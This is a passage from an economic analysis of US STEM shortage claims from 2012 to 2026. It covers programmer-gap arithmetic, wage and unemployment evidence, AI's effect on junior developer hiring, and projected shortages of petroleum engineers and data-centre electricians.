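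Other trials suggest that the amount of extra training and the pay in the target occupation matter most. Three more recent sector programs in health care, which Katz and colleagues reviewed, had no detectable effect on earnings after three years. They added little to the training that the control groups got elsewhere and aimed at fairly low-paid jobs. A program for manufacturing workers in Illinois, which aimed at well-paid jobs, increased the share with certificates by 55 percentage points and raised earnings by 28 percent in the second year. A program at Pima Community College in Arizona does not fit this pattern, because it greatly increased health care qualifications without raising earnings by the third year. However, its courses were long, and Project Quest, whose courses were also long, showed no clear gain until the fourth year.

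None of these trials can show whether training fees reduced the need for H-1B workers, because most participants were not preparing for jobs that H-1B workers do. A successful program also doesn't prove that there was a shortage. Per Scholas graduates may have taken jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got, in which case employers were not short of people and part of the graduates' gain came at those applicants' expense. An experiment in France, also cited by Katz and colleagues, found that help for young job seekers made other job seekers less likely to find work where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Whether there was a shortage therefore matters even for a program that works, because the trainees' higher pay is mostly a gain for the economy as well if the jobs would otherwise have stayed empty.

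## The campaign for more programmers, 2012 to 2026

Two claims from 2012 turned the old complaint about a shortage of scientists into a campaign to teach Americans to write software. In February the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and executives advising President Obama, called for a million additional STEM graduates over ten years. In September Microsoft compared a forecast of computing jobs with the number of computing degrees. Campaigners soon recast this comparison as a warning that by 2020 there would be a million more computing jobs than students to fill them.

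### One million more graduates

Most of PCAST's *Engage to Excel* (2012) concerns teaching, which is worth improving whether or not employers are short of graduates. Fewer than 40 percent of students who entered college planning to major in a STEM field finished a STEM degree, and many of those who left had done well in introductory courses but found them dull. PCAST calculated that raising that share to 50 percent would produce 72,500 more degrees a year, almost three-quarters of its target. Some of its evidence on how to do this was good. In a small randomized trial at the University of Michigan, research work with a professor in the second year cut the share of Black students who left science majors from 20 to 11 percent, and the share of white students from 5.5 to 1.4 percent.

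The target of a million came from job forecasts. Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce had projected that STEM occupations would grow from 5.0 to 5.3 percent of American jobs between 2008 and 2018, which PCAST treated as equivalent to a million jobs. Colleges were awarding about 300,000 STEM bachelor's and associate degrees a year, or 3 million in a decade. PCAST added the million new jobs to the 3 million expected degrees and concluded that colleges needed to produce 100,000 more graduates a year, an increase of a third.

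That addition makes sense only if other openings would use up all 3 million graduates, and an appendix to the same document suggests they would not. The Georgetown center projected 2.77 million STEM openings between 2008 and 2018, counting both new jobs and jobs left by people who needed to be replaced, and 2.3 million of them would require an associate degree or more. On those figures, colleges would award about 700,000 more degrees than there were openings for graduates, even without a new program.

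A defender of PCAST could point out that, according to the appendix, only 29.3 percent of the 11.4 million people in the workforce with a STEM bachelor's degree in 2009 had STEM jobs. At that rate, 3 million graduates would supply only about 880,000 people for the 2.3 million openings. But the same rate weakens the case for the remedy, because a million extra graduates would add fewer than 300,000 STEM workers. The argument also leaves out STEM workers without STEM bachelor's degrees. Only 42.3 percent of people in STEM occupations had one, so employers were already filling more than half of these jobs with other workers.

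PCAST tied its target of one million more STEM graduates to what the country would need to "retain its historical preeminence in science and technology." Arrow and Capron would have called this a shortage of demand, since no employer had offered to hire the extra graduates. The administration still made the target a formal goal for all federal agencies, according to UC Davis' *One Decade, One Million more STEM Graduates* (2012).

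### A million more jobs than students

The comparison of jobs with students goes back to Microsoft's *A National Talent Strategy*. In it, the company asked Congress for 20,000 more visas and 20,000 more green cards a year for people with STEM skills. Employers would pay $10,000 for each visa and $15,000 for each green card, raising up to $500 million a year for American schools and colleges. The plan was a larger version of the training fee Congress had attached to the H-1B visa in 1998.

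Microsoft supported its request with a Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast of 1.22 million openings between 2010 and 2020, or about 122,300 a year, in computer work that required at least a bachelor's degree. Colleges had awarded 59,731 computer science degrees at all levels in 2010, of which 40,107 were bachelor's degrees. In a speech that Microsoft published, Brad Smith left out the higher degrees and said the economy would create 120,000 jobs a year requiring a bachelor's degree in computer science, although the forecast covered jobs that required a bachelor's degree in any subject.

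Code.org, a nonprofit whose donors include Microsoft, popularized a bigger gap. It compared the bureau's forecast of about 1.4 million openings in all computer occupations, including jobs that need no degree, with the 400,000 bachelor's degrees that ten years at the 2010 rate would have produced. *Claim of 1.4 million computer science jobs*, a page on a personal data site, traces the claim and lists the number of degrees colleges later awarded. The table rebuilds the calculation from those figures and Hira's count for 2020.

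| What the calculation compares, 2010 to 2020 | Openings | Computing graduates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: degree-level jobs and computing degrees at all levels | 1,223,000 | 597,000 | 626,000 |
| Code.org: all computer jobs and bachelor's degrees at the 2010 rate | 1,400,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The same, with actual degrees to 2015 and no growth afterwards | 1,400,000 | 561,000 | 839,000 |
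| The same, with steady growth from 2015 to the actual number in 2020 | 1,400,000 | about 670,000 | about 730,000 |
| Newly created jobs only, with the same graduates | 759,000 | about 670,000 | about 90,000 |

The last row leaves out about 607,000 openings that arise when people retire or change careers. Employers have to fill those too, so the row understates demand, but it shows how much of the million depends on counting replacements as new jobs. Code.org's choice of 2010 as the starting point, a year near the bottom, also made the gap look wider. Colleges had awarded 38,496 computing bachelor's degrees in 2009, the fewest since the technology bust, and anyone who held the 2010 number constant was assuming that students would never return. Commerce and Peter House had also made the gap look wider by choosing peak years for their comparisons.

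The largest error was comparing all the openings with only one source of workers, a mistake GAO had criticized in 1998. The Economic Policy Institute's *STEM labor shortages?*, a reply to Microsoft, showed that only 32 percent of college graduates in computer occupations in 2003 had a computing degree, as did 41 percent of software engineers. If new hires followed the same pattern, about 39,100 of the 122,300 yearly openings Microsoft cited would go to people with computing degrees, almost exactly the number of computing bachelor's degrees awarded in 2010. As in 1997, the reported gap was close to normal for the occupation, though some employers may have settled for people they did not want.

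People repeated the figure without its qualifications, as they had the forecast of 675,000. A White House fact sheet in December 2014 and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016 both used the 1.4 million and 400,000 figures. NEA (2015), the country's largest teachers' union, called all 1.4 million openings new jobs and credited both numbers to the Labor Department. *America's Untapped Opportunity*, a set of slides on a New York school district's website, described the difference as a million "unfilled programming jobs." Constantinescu (2016), in *Computer Science*, reported a think tank's finding that the country would be a million qualified graduates short by 2020, although by then colleges were awarding 50 percent more degrees than the calculation assumed. Jennifer Chi, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explained that the bureau had not projected the shortage and that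 the comparison was incorrect.

### Jobs, pay and vacancies in the 2010s

Demand for software skills grew faster than the campaigners expected, but the jobs did not stay empty as they had predicted. The bureau had forecast about 760,000 additional computer jobs over the decade. Hira found that it had underestimated growth in computer and mathematical work by more than half, so the true increase was more than 1.5 million filled jobs. Even if all of the roughly 670,000 computing graduates had taken one, more than half of the additional workers would have come from elsewhere.

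Pay did not rise as one would expect in a general shortage. The Economic Policy Institute calculated that the average hourly wage of college graduates in computer and mathematical jobs rose 5.3 percent after inflation between 2000 and 2011, from $37.27 to $39.24. The comparison begins at the peak of the technology boom, which makes growth look slow, but later periods look similar. Hira reported in Issues in Science and Technology that real pay in these occupations fell by 0.4 percent between 2016 and 2021, while it rose by 3.3 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for accountants. Real pay also fell for software developers, the largest and most skilled group.

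People who argued that there was a shortage had a reasonable reply. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2013), a Washington technology think tank, pointed out that pay had risen for software developers and fallen for programmers, who do more routine coding. A flat average could therefore hide rising pay for the more skilled work. *A STEM Workforce Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, includes a reply to Hira arguing more generally that there are different gaps for different skills rather than a single skills gap. An influx of young graduates also lowers average pay, and official earnings figures may miss the company shares that large technology firms give their engineers. So pay at the top of the market could have risen much more than Hira's averages show.

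Employers also advertised heavily. HuffPost's *Don't Believe the Naysayers* cited a count by the advocacy group Change the Equation of nearly two STEM job adverts for every unemployed STEM worker between 2009 and 2012. The count included health care, and one job can produce several adverts, but the ratio is notable for years when unemployment was high almost everywhere. Microsoft had more than 3,400 open posts for researchers, developers and engineers in August 2012, up 34 percent in a year. The Economic Policy Institute answered that the company had laid off at least 5,000 people during the recession and that 93 percent of the people it offered jobs accepted. An employer with that acceptance rate is probably not losing many candidates over pay, and may instead be selective or slow to hire.

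Unemployment was the weakest evidence for the campaign. PCAST's appendix put it at 5.2 percent in computer occupations in 2009, up from 2.8 percent a year earlier. Microsoft's figure of 3.4 percent for 2012 was lower but still well above normal, which the institute put at about 2 percent based on periods when national unemployment was between 4 and 5 percent. In such periods since the end of the 2001 recession, the rate for computer workers had never exceeded 2.4 percent.

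Arrow and Capron's model, in which pay keeps rising while demand outgrows supply, helps explain how jobs could grow quickly while pay stayed flat. If demand grew by some 150,000 jobs a year and pay barely moved relative to other professions, either a small raise was enough to attract many people, or supply was growing nearly as fast as demand for other reasons, such as visas and rising enrollment. In either case, the country did not need a special effort to fill the jobs. Some firms may well have been short of experienced developers for much of the decade, but the occupation as a whole grew without outbidding other professions for workers.

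In a 2014 interview with Education Week (Herold, 2014, *Q&A*), Michael Teitelbaum said that shortage claims by then came largely from IT and computing companies. He thought some companies believed the claims, while others knew that talk of a shortage was the best way to get more visas. He still supported better mathematics and science teaching, because students with those skills do well in almost any field.

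### Skills that go out of date

Employers can be right about a skill shortage even when average wages are flat, if the skills in demand keep changing. Deming and Noray argue in *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018) that technological change introduces new skills into STEM jobs and makes old ones obsolete, so employers always seem to be short of the newest skills while the advantage of people who trained earlier erodes. The wage premium for a degree in an applied STEM subject, such as computer science or engineering, starts high and falls by more than half in the first ten years of work.

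Suppose a computing graduate starts at $70,000 and a history graduate at $50,000, a 40 percent advantage. Ten years later the history graduate earns $80,000. If the advantage has halved, the computing graduate earns $96,000. That is still a good salary, but a student who expected the 40 percent advantage to last would have counted on $112,000.

In the later version, *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), Deming and Noray measured how quickly jobs change by comparing the skills employers listed in nearly all online job adverts between 2007 and 2019. In their account, pay climbs steadily when skills change slowly, because each year of experience adds to what a worker knows, but levels off when they change fast, because much of what a worker learned five years ago is no longer useful. Graduates in computer science, engineering and business tend to move out of the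 fastest-changing occupations as they gain experience.

Some of the narrowing could be because graduates in other subjects often start in poor jobs and catch up later. But the pattern also fits the French technology workers Hombert and Matray studied, who started ahead and ended up behind. So a high starting salary can reflect a real scarcity of new skills without showing that the country has too few people in the occupation. A recruitment campaign that quotes starting salaries will overstate what a degree is worth over a career. A specific programming skill that a 14-year-old learns at school is also likely to be out of date by the time they look for work.

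### Coding classes, bootcamps and larger degree programs

Code.org's best-known project was the Hour of Code, a week of introductory lessons that it first ran in December 2013. A month later, Code.org's founder, Hadi Partovi, told a House subcommittee that more than 17 million American students had taken part and that the country had over 580,000 open computing jobs. About 3.7 million people worked in computer occupations at the time, so his figure would have meant roughly one vacancy for every six workers, nearly as implausible as ITAA's estimate in 1998. Code.org also lobbied states to let computer science count toward the mathematics or science credits required for high school graduation. Five states changed their policies in 2013. According to a later Code.org page, *Why Computer Science?*, 29 states had policies to give all high school students access to the subject, and 51 percent of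 public high schools taught it.

Teaching children to program is a very slow response to a shortage, though there are good reasons to do it that do not depend on the job market, as there are for teaching biology. A 15-year-old who took part in the first Hour of Code could have finished a computing degree in 2020 and found work easily, while a 10-year-old who took part that same week would have graduated in 2025, when beginners were struggling to find jobs. In *Closing the Computing Labor Shortage with Computing in Schools*, Guzdial noted early on that experts disagreed about whether there was a shortage, and asked whether better STEM education would affect one.

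Colleges did produce many more computing graduates.

| Year | Bachelor's degrees in computer science |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 38,496 |
| 2012 | 47,960 |
| 2015 | 60,309 |
| 2020 | 97,047 |

The campaign cannot have caused the early part of this growth, because most students who graduated in 2015 had enrolled in 2011, before PCAST or Microsoft published anything. The causes of the later growth are harder to separate, since publicity, high starting salaries and the success of technology companies all encouraged students to enroll. Students who enrolled between 2012 and 2017 would normally have graduated between 2016 and 2021, while hiring was still strong, so demand lasted long enough for the first students who responded to the campaign, and several classes after them, to finish their training.

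Private coding bootcamps, which teach software development in a few months, promised a faster route. Their main evidence was the share of their graduates who found jobs, which is a weak measure without a control group and was not always accurate. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took action against BloomTech, formerly Lambda School. The company had advertised that between 71 and 86 percent of its students found jobs within six months, but had reported a figure closer to 50 percent to investors.

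The most reliable evidence on short computing courses comes from the randomized trials of Per Scholas, which raised its students' earnings, and TechHire, which did not. Neither result applies directly to the typical bootcamp, which taught a different skill to people with more education.

### The reversal after 2022

Hiring of programmers surged during the pandemic, when shops, schools and offices moved online, and adverts for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) report in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* that during the boom, computer science majors got job offers without applying. By September 2026, about 7.1 percent of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering were unemployed, according to an Associated Press analysis, and graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic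 studies had higher employment rates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among all recent graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026.

Beginners have suffered most. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit Girls Who Code showing that job adverts for beginning developers fell by 27 percent in four years, while pay for senior developers jumped. Nicholas Mattei, a professor at Tulane University, told the Associated Press that employers now wanted graduates who could go straight into something like a middle management role, which he called "kind of crazy."

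A shortage of experienced developers combined with a surplus of new ones would produce these results. Employers in the TechHire trial had shown the same preference for experience. More degrees would not help employers who want experience unless somebody also gave it to new graduates.

The number of graduates was still rising when demand for programmers began to fall. The Associated Press counted about 362,000 recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering in 2024, three times as many as ten years earlier. Enrollment then declined, and by the spring of 2026 it had fallen by 8.4 percent in computer and information science at four-year colleges. In the fall, undergraduate enrollment fell by more than 12 percent, according to National Student Clearinghouse data in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years,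 undergraduate programs lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programs lost 27 percent.

Students also left the field after the bust of the early 2000s, and demand for programmers later recovered. It is unclear whether the cause is different now, since AI can do much of the work that companies used to give to junior programmers.

### AI, interest rates and the number of graduates

The most influential evidence that AI is to blame comes from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms over several years and grouped workers by age and by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of young workers fell in highly exposed occupations such as software development and customer service, while employment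 of older workers in those occupations held steady or grew. According to figures the Associated Press cited in September 2026, employment of exposed workers in their early twenties was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations.

The difference between age groups rules out some explanations. If technology companies had merely had a few bad years, older developers would probably have lost jobs too, although firms that stop hiring do hurt beginners first. The growing number of graduates cannot explain the result alone either, because more applicants for the same number of jobs would raise graduates' unemployment rate without reducing the number of young people at work. The Associated Press's jobless rate reflects both the extra graduates and the loss of jobs, while the payroll records mainly capture the loss of jobs.

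Timing is the main difficulty in attributing the fall in programmer hiring to AI. ChatGPT could not do much of a programmer's work in late 2022, yet hiring was already falling. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to invest in software that would pay off years later. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job adverts in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises and before ChatGPT, and Morgan Frank and colleagues found much the same. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, adds two more possible causes, excessive hiring during the pandemic and remote work, which made beginners less attractive because they learn more slowly away from their colleagues.

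Brynjolfsson and his co-authors responded by adding controls for such factors. With these controls, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. This makes it less likely that AI started the slump but more likely that AI is prolonging it, since by 2024 many more companies used AI and it could write far better code.

Other researchers, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, looked for an effect in the government's household survey and did not find one. In the SIEPR review's update of their figures to 2026, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed. These figures do not contradict the payroll study, because they cover workers of all ages and a fall among a small group of beginners would hardly show. The government also classifies unemployed people by their last job,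 so it does not count a computing graduate who has never worked as a developer as an unemployed developer. The survey is therefore good evidence against mass job losses but poor evidence about new graduates.

Guillermo Gallacher of Indeed found in July 2026 that adverts for developers had grown faster over the previous year than adverts for other occupations, but Federal Reserve analysis of Indeed's data still shows far fewer than at the peak. For example, if adverts fell from 100 to 35 and then grew by 15 percent, they would reach only about 40. Lichtenberg's figures suggest that much of any recovery will go to experienced developers, although an overall count of adverts cannot show this.

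Studies of firms that use AI are mostly reassuring so far. Economists at the Federal Reserve found no sign that firms reduced their job adverts after adopting it, and firms that bought AI services through the payments company Ramp increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years. Firms that are already growing are more likely to buy new technology, so the Ramp result does not show that AI created the jobs. Statements by executives are even less reliable because, as the Washington research institute Brookings noted in a 2026 review, a chief executive would rather attribute a layoff to AI than admit to having hired too many people.

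The Brookings review concluded that the evidence was inconclusive and that it was premature to claim AI was harming particular groups of workers. That conclusion is fair for the years before 2024, when higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom explain most of what happened. It seems too cautious for the years since. The decline among beginners has continued, it is concentrated in occupations where AI is most useful, and much of the published evidence covers a period before AI agents could complete a day's programming work without help. AI is probably now one of the main reasons beginners cannot find work, along with the larger graduating classes that colleges produced for a job market that no longer exists.

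Experiments with early AI tools suggested that the tools would make beginners better value for employers. In one trial that the SIEPR review describes, programmers who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, finished a task 56 percent faster, and less experienced programmers gained most. But once AI can write a whole program, an employer mainly needs someone who can judge whether the program is right. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, told the Associated Press that experienced workers are more likely to have this skill.

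Camp has urged companies to keep hiring beginners, because firms that do not will have no mid-career staff in a few years. But each company has a reason to hire people trained elsewhere instead, which is how Katz and colleagues explain why employers underinvest in general skills. If enough companies do this, they may create a real shortage of experienced developers in the 2030s. Extra places on computing courses would not prevent it, because beginners would still lack first jobs.

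## Petroleum engineers and data centre electricians

Averages for computer occupations could not show whether firms were short of senior developers, and averages for all of science and engineering show even less. In 2015, Yi Xue and Richard Larson divided the STEM workforce by field, degree and type of employer in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review* and found both shortages and surpluses. They compared the labor market to a taxi rank, where either passengers or taxis may be waiting, depending on the place and time. They drew on published studies, official statistics, newspaper reports and interviews with 18 recruiters.

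| Field | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum engineers | Shortage | Rising pay after inflation |
| Software developers | Shortage | Unemployment down from 4 percent in 2011 to 2.2 percent in early 2013 |
| Systems engineers and others in defense | Shortage | 800 funded posts open for 90 days or more |
| PhDs in nuclear engineering and materials science who are US citizens | Shortage | Recruiters' difficulties |
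| Chemists | Surplus | Unemployment of 4.6 percent in 2012, the highest in 40 years |
| Biomedical PhDs | Surplus | More of them in jobs that do not involve research |
| PhDs who want to be professors | Surplus | About seven new engineering PhDs, and four in biology, for each professor's post that falls vacant |

Hiring rules caused some of these shortages. Defense contractors often have to hire US citizens, and one recruiter had dozens of qualified foreign applicants who were ineligible. The numbers were also small; one large contractor needed only about a dozen people in each scarce field. Unemployment among all electrical engineers rose from 3.4 percent in 2011 to 6.5 percent in early 2013, while government employers still complained that they could not find any with doctorates. In the table, rising pay supports only the claim about petroleum engineers.

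### Petroleum engineers and the price of oil

Even Hal Salzman, one of the most persistent critics of shortage claims, made an exception for petroleum engineers. In 2013, he and two colleagues calculated that American colleges had historically produced about 50 percent more engineering graduates each year than engineering employers hired. But in petroleum engineering, job openings, salaries and student numbers had all risen sharply within a few years, according to ASEE Prism, the magazine of the American Society for Engineering Education.

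The cause was the price of oil. A barrel of American crude cost about $30 in 2003 and, after a brief collapse during the financial crisis, around $95 for most of the period from 2011 to the middle of 2014. At that price companies could make money by drilling in shale, which takes many more wells than a conventional field. Few mid-career engineers were available because the occupation had declined through the 1980s and 1990s. By 2013 new petroleum engineers were starting on more than $90,000, well above graduates in any other subject. Colleges went from awarding a few hundred petroleum engineering degrees a year in the early 2000s to more than a thousand. Students responded to the pay without a national campaign to persuade them, and Salzman, Leonard Lynn and Daniel Kuehn later studied this market as a case of supply responding to pay.

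The shortage also lasted long enough to reward the first people who responded to it. Students who enrolled in 2004 graduated in 2008, and those who enrolled in 2009 graduated in 2013, near the peak of the boom.

Between mid-2014 and early 2016, the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel to under $30, and the number of rigs drilling for oil in the United States dropped from about 1,600 to just over 300. Existing wells kept producing, but much of a petroleum engineer's work is planning new ones, and companies laid off experienced staff and withdrew job offers to graduates. Colleges could not react as fast. A student who enrolled in the fall of 2013, when pay and job openings were near their peak, finished in 2017. The number of petroleum engineering degrees peaked around then at roughly 2,000 a year, then fell steeply as students stayed away.

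Part of this would probably have happened anyway. When an occupation's yearly intake grows to several times its size in a decade, starting pay is likely to fall, as in the cobweb model, even if its customers keep spending. The fall in the oil price made the correction much harsher. In 2013, pay, vacancies and unemployment all correctly indicated a shortage, but none of them could help an 18-year-old predict the oil price in 2017.

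### How many workers the data centres are said to lack

Electricians are the current equivalent. In September 2026 the head of Google's data centre work said that "hundreds of thousands" of skilled trade jobs were open across the country (Fore, 2026). Microsoft has made similar complaints, and Darrell West of Brookings called the electrician shortage "quite dire" in a Fortune (2026) article. Such statements are based on a handful of estimates that measure quite different things.

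| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Builders and Contractors | 349,000 in 2026, 456,000 in 2027 | New workers of every kind for the whole construction industry |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | 63,000 to 140,000 by 2030 | Extra trades workers for data centres and their power supply |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 81,000 a year to 2034 | Job openings for electricians, including those that retirements create |

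The most quoted of these estimates comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a construction trade association. According to Design Cost Data's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds*, ABC multiplies the forecast increase in construction spending by about 3,450 jobs per $1 billion and adjusts for current job openings, unemployment and expected retirements. An extra $10 billion of spending therefore adds about 34,500 workers to the total, whether it goes on data centres or apartment blocks.

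ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, said that retirements accounted for most of the 2026 figure, despite the boom in AI construction. ABC's estimates have fallen as that boom has grown. NCCER's *Construction Needs 349K New Workers in 2026* (2026) lists them as 546,000 for 2023, 501,000 for 2024, 439,000 for 2025 and 349,000 for 2026. The estimates are also unstable. In January 2025 ABC expected the industry to need 499,000 new workers in 2026, according to Contractor Supply Magazine's *Construction Industry Must Gain 439,000 Workers in 2025* (2025), but a year later it cut that by 30 percent because spending forecasts had weakened. ENR's *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* pointed out that the lower number reflects less building, not more workers. ABC used the same announcement to ask Congress for a new work visa system, much as Microsoft had in 2012.

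The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked a narrower and better question in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*. It multiplied the megawatts of capacity it expected companies to build by the labor each megawatt takes, which it estimated at about 5 person-years for a data centre, 6 for the power plants that supply it and 0.05 for transmission lines. In the high scenario, AI spreads as electricity once did and investment continues through 2030, which requires about 140,000 trades workers beyond current capacity. The middle scenario, modeled on the personal computer, has investment leveling off around 2028 and requires just over 100,000. The low scenario, modeled on the dot-com boom, peaks in 2025 and still requires 63,000.

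CSIS called these scenarios "not predictions but sensitivity tests." Its short summary, *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*, nevertheless gives only the high figure, as the number of workers the country "will need." The forecast of 675,000 missing scientists lost its conditions similarly, though over several years and as many people repeated it. The top of the CSIS range may be closer to the truth than the bottom. Spending was still growing in the fall of 2026, so the scenario with a peak in 2025 is already out of date.

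The CSIS method also allows a rough estimate for electricians alone. CSIS assumes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work per megawatt of AI data centre, compared with 200 to 400 per megawatt for an ordinary office building. If companies add 50,000 megawatts by 2030, as in the high scenario, they would need 90 million hours, or 45,000 years of full-time work. Spread evenly over five years, that would occupy about 9,000 electricians at any one time, little more than 1 percent of the 818,700 electricians' jobs the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in 2024. Power plants would need additional electricians, and the true hours per megawatt may be higher, but even three times as many electricians would be a little over 3 percent of the trade.

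That is hard to reconcile with a dire national shortage but easier to reconcile with severe local ones, because most of the construction is in a few metropolitan areas and many electricians spend their careers wiring houses or maintaining factories. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main electricians' union, claims that electrical work makes up 45 to 70 percent of a data centre's construction cost. This does not change the calculation, because electricians supply about 18 percent of the labor on site in CSIS's figures, and the cost presumably includes transformers, switchgear and other expensive equipment.

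### Openings reported as shortages

The government's figure of 81,000 openings a year for electricians has been the most badly misreported. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that the number of electricians' jobs would grow by 77,400 over ten years, or about 7,700 a year. The other 73,000 or so yearly openings arise because people retire or move to other work, and employers already fill openings like these every year. The business news site Quartz reported the figure as "a shortage of around 81,000 electricians per year." Code.org's claim of a million missing programmers also came largely from counting replacement openings as if nobody would fill them.

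Another popular claim is that about 10,000 electricians leave the trade each year and only 7,000 enter. IBEW Local 3, the union's New York City branch, repeated it in a 2024 article for its members. With around 800,000 electricians at work, 10,000 departures a year would mean the average electrician stayed in the trade for eighty years. The same article said the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment to grow by 6 percent a year, which would increase it by almost 80 percent in ten years, but the bureau's projections are for growth over a whole decade.

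Google's claim of "hundreds of thousands" of open jobs is more plausible, but it covers far more than data centres. *Where the Data Center Boom Could Strain the Skilled Trades*, a study by the private firm GracePort, put unfilled jobs in construction at 3.0 percent in April 2026, up from 2.4 percent a year earlier. The industry employs a little over 8 million people, so that is about 250,000 vacancies, for roofers and office staff as well as electricians. The increase is evidence that hiring got harder, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty was in hiring electricians.

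Percentage increases in demand are even less useful. Fortune (2026) cited the staffing company Randstad's finding that demand for robotics technicians had risen by 107 percent and for heating and cooling engineers by 67 percent. Either increase could amount to a few thousand extra jobs, and Randstad earns its money by supplying workers to employers who say they are short of them.

### What electricians are paid

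The median electrician earned $62,350 in May 2024, about 10 percent more than the median for all construction trades and 26 percent more than the median for all workers. A shortage should widen these gaps, but Payscale, a company that sells salary data, found that pay for two categories of mid-career electrician rose by only 1.2 and 1.6 percent in the most recent year, compared with an average of 3.5 percent across all industries. Pay rose by 0.8 percent for plumbers at a similar career stage and by 8.6 percent for refrigeration technicians, whose skills data centres also need for cooling.

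The comparison is not exact, because the 3.5 percent comes from a separate survey of employers' salary budgets. Payscale's figures may also miss overtime, and *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) reports that union electricians on data centre projects have been getting a lot of it. An employer who is short of electricians can offer sixty hours a week instead of raising the hourly rate, especially where a union contract has fixed that rate. Still, an influx of poorly paid beginners cannot easily explain the result, since these are mid-career jobs. A severe national shortage should have left some sign in these figures.

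The wage test gives a different result near the big projects. CSIS says electricians with data centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year, 28 to 92 percent above the national median, though some of that premium surely reflects seniority and high local prices. Workers with specialized technical skills can double their wages by moving to data centre projects, according to reports cited by Oxford Economics. Building costs in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas rose by more than 7 percent in a year, compared with 3.9 percent nationally. Basu said many data centre projects were so urgent that they were "paying significantly higher wages for electricians" (EnergyNow, 2026). Contractors in Virginia, Georgia and the Carolinas also reported persistent shortages in surveys by the Associated General Contractors.

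Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America’s AI Data Center Hotspots* uses records from Gusto's payroll business to compare the hotspots directly with other areas. Trades employment at its small-business customers grew by roughly 25 to 28 percent in a year, both in the hotspots and elsewhere. Employment of heating and cooling mechanics, however, grew 41 percent faster in the hotspots. Construction managers' pay was much higher in the hotspots, but their employment grew by only 4.9 percent there, compared with 27.5 percent elsewhere. One would expect this pattern if small firms were bidding for a fixed number of experienced managers and losing them to bigger firms.

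There is probably a dynamic shortage of electricians with several years' experience in the places where data centres are being built. Elsewhere, the labour market for electricians is normal or slack. EC&M's *2026 Construction Forecast* describes a "K-shaped economy" for electrical contractors, in which data centre work grows at high double-digit rates and firms without any nearby have much weaker prospects. The pressure on engineers in the 1950s was similarly uneven. Travel pay, temporary housing and easier movement between states are better first responses to a local shortage like this than a national recruitment drive.

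### Four or five years to train, two and a half to build

Most electricians learn through an apprenticeship that combines paid work with some classes. The IBEW's standard program takes five years and 10,000 hours of work, while non-union programs take four years and 8,000 hours. The non-union programs are the fastest legal route, according to a July article in Quartz (2026) that compares training times with building schedules. Work on the flagship campus of Stargate, the data centre project led by OpenAI, began in Abilene, Texas, in the second quarter of 2024. The first two buildings had power within a year, and the research group Epoch AI expected all eight to be complete by the end of 2026. An apprentice who started when construction began could not have qualified until 2028, more than a year after the expected completion date.

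Unlike petroleum engineering students, apprentice electricians work on real sites under supervision from their first year, so they add to the supply of labor and earn wages while they train. If the boom ends after three years, an apprentice has lost much less than a graduate with college debts, provided that an employer will keep them on for the remaining hours of training.

That proviso matters, because a person can't become an apprentice without a contractor to employ them. There is no shortage of applicants. Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose by more than 70 percent between 2022 and 2024, by one research firm's count, and a training scheme for fiber installers drew 35,000 applications in its first week. The IBEW has more fully trained electricians, line workers and apprentices than ever before. CSIS considers the lack of instructors the biggest limit on expanding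 training, since an instructor might earn $50,000 to $70,000 and could make far more on a building site. Campaigns that tell school leavers about six-figure pay will attract more applicants without increasing the number who get trained.

The research firm Mathematica found that only about 45 percent of people in registered apprenticeships completed them. At that rate, the trade would have to take on 20,000 apprentices to produce the 9,000 electricians calculated above. Completion might improve if apprentices earned more at the start. CSIS notes that beginners' wages often fall short of the cost of living in the cities where data centres are being built.

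The Workforce Intelligence Lab, which Quartz quotes, concludes that "no wage increase" can do much to expand the supply of qualified electricians in the near term. That is close to true for the number of new licenses, but supply to a particular site is much more flexible, because electricians can move from housing or offices, travel from other states, work overtime or put off retirement. Higher pay encourages all of these, which is why developers in a hurry are offering it. Other customers then wait longer or pay more for the same work.

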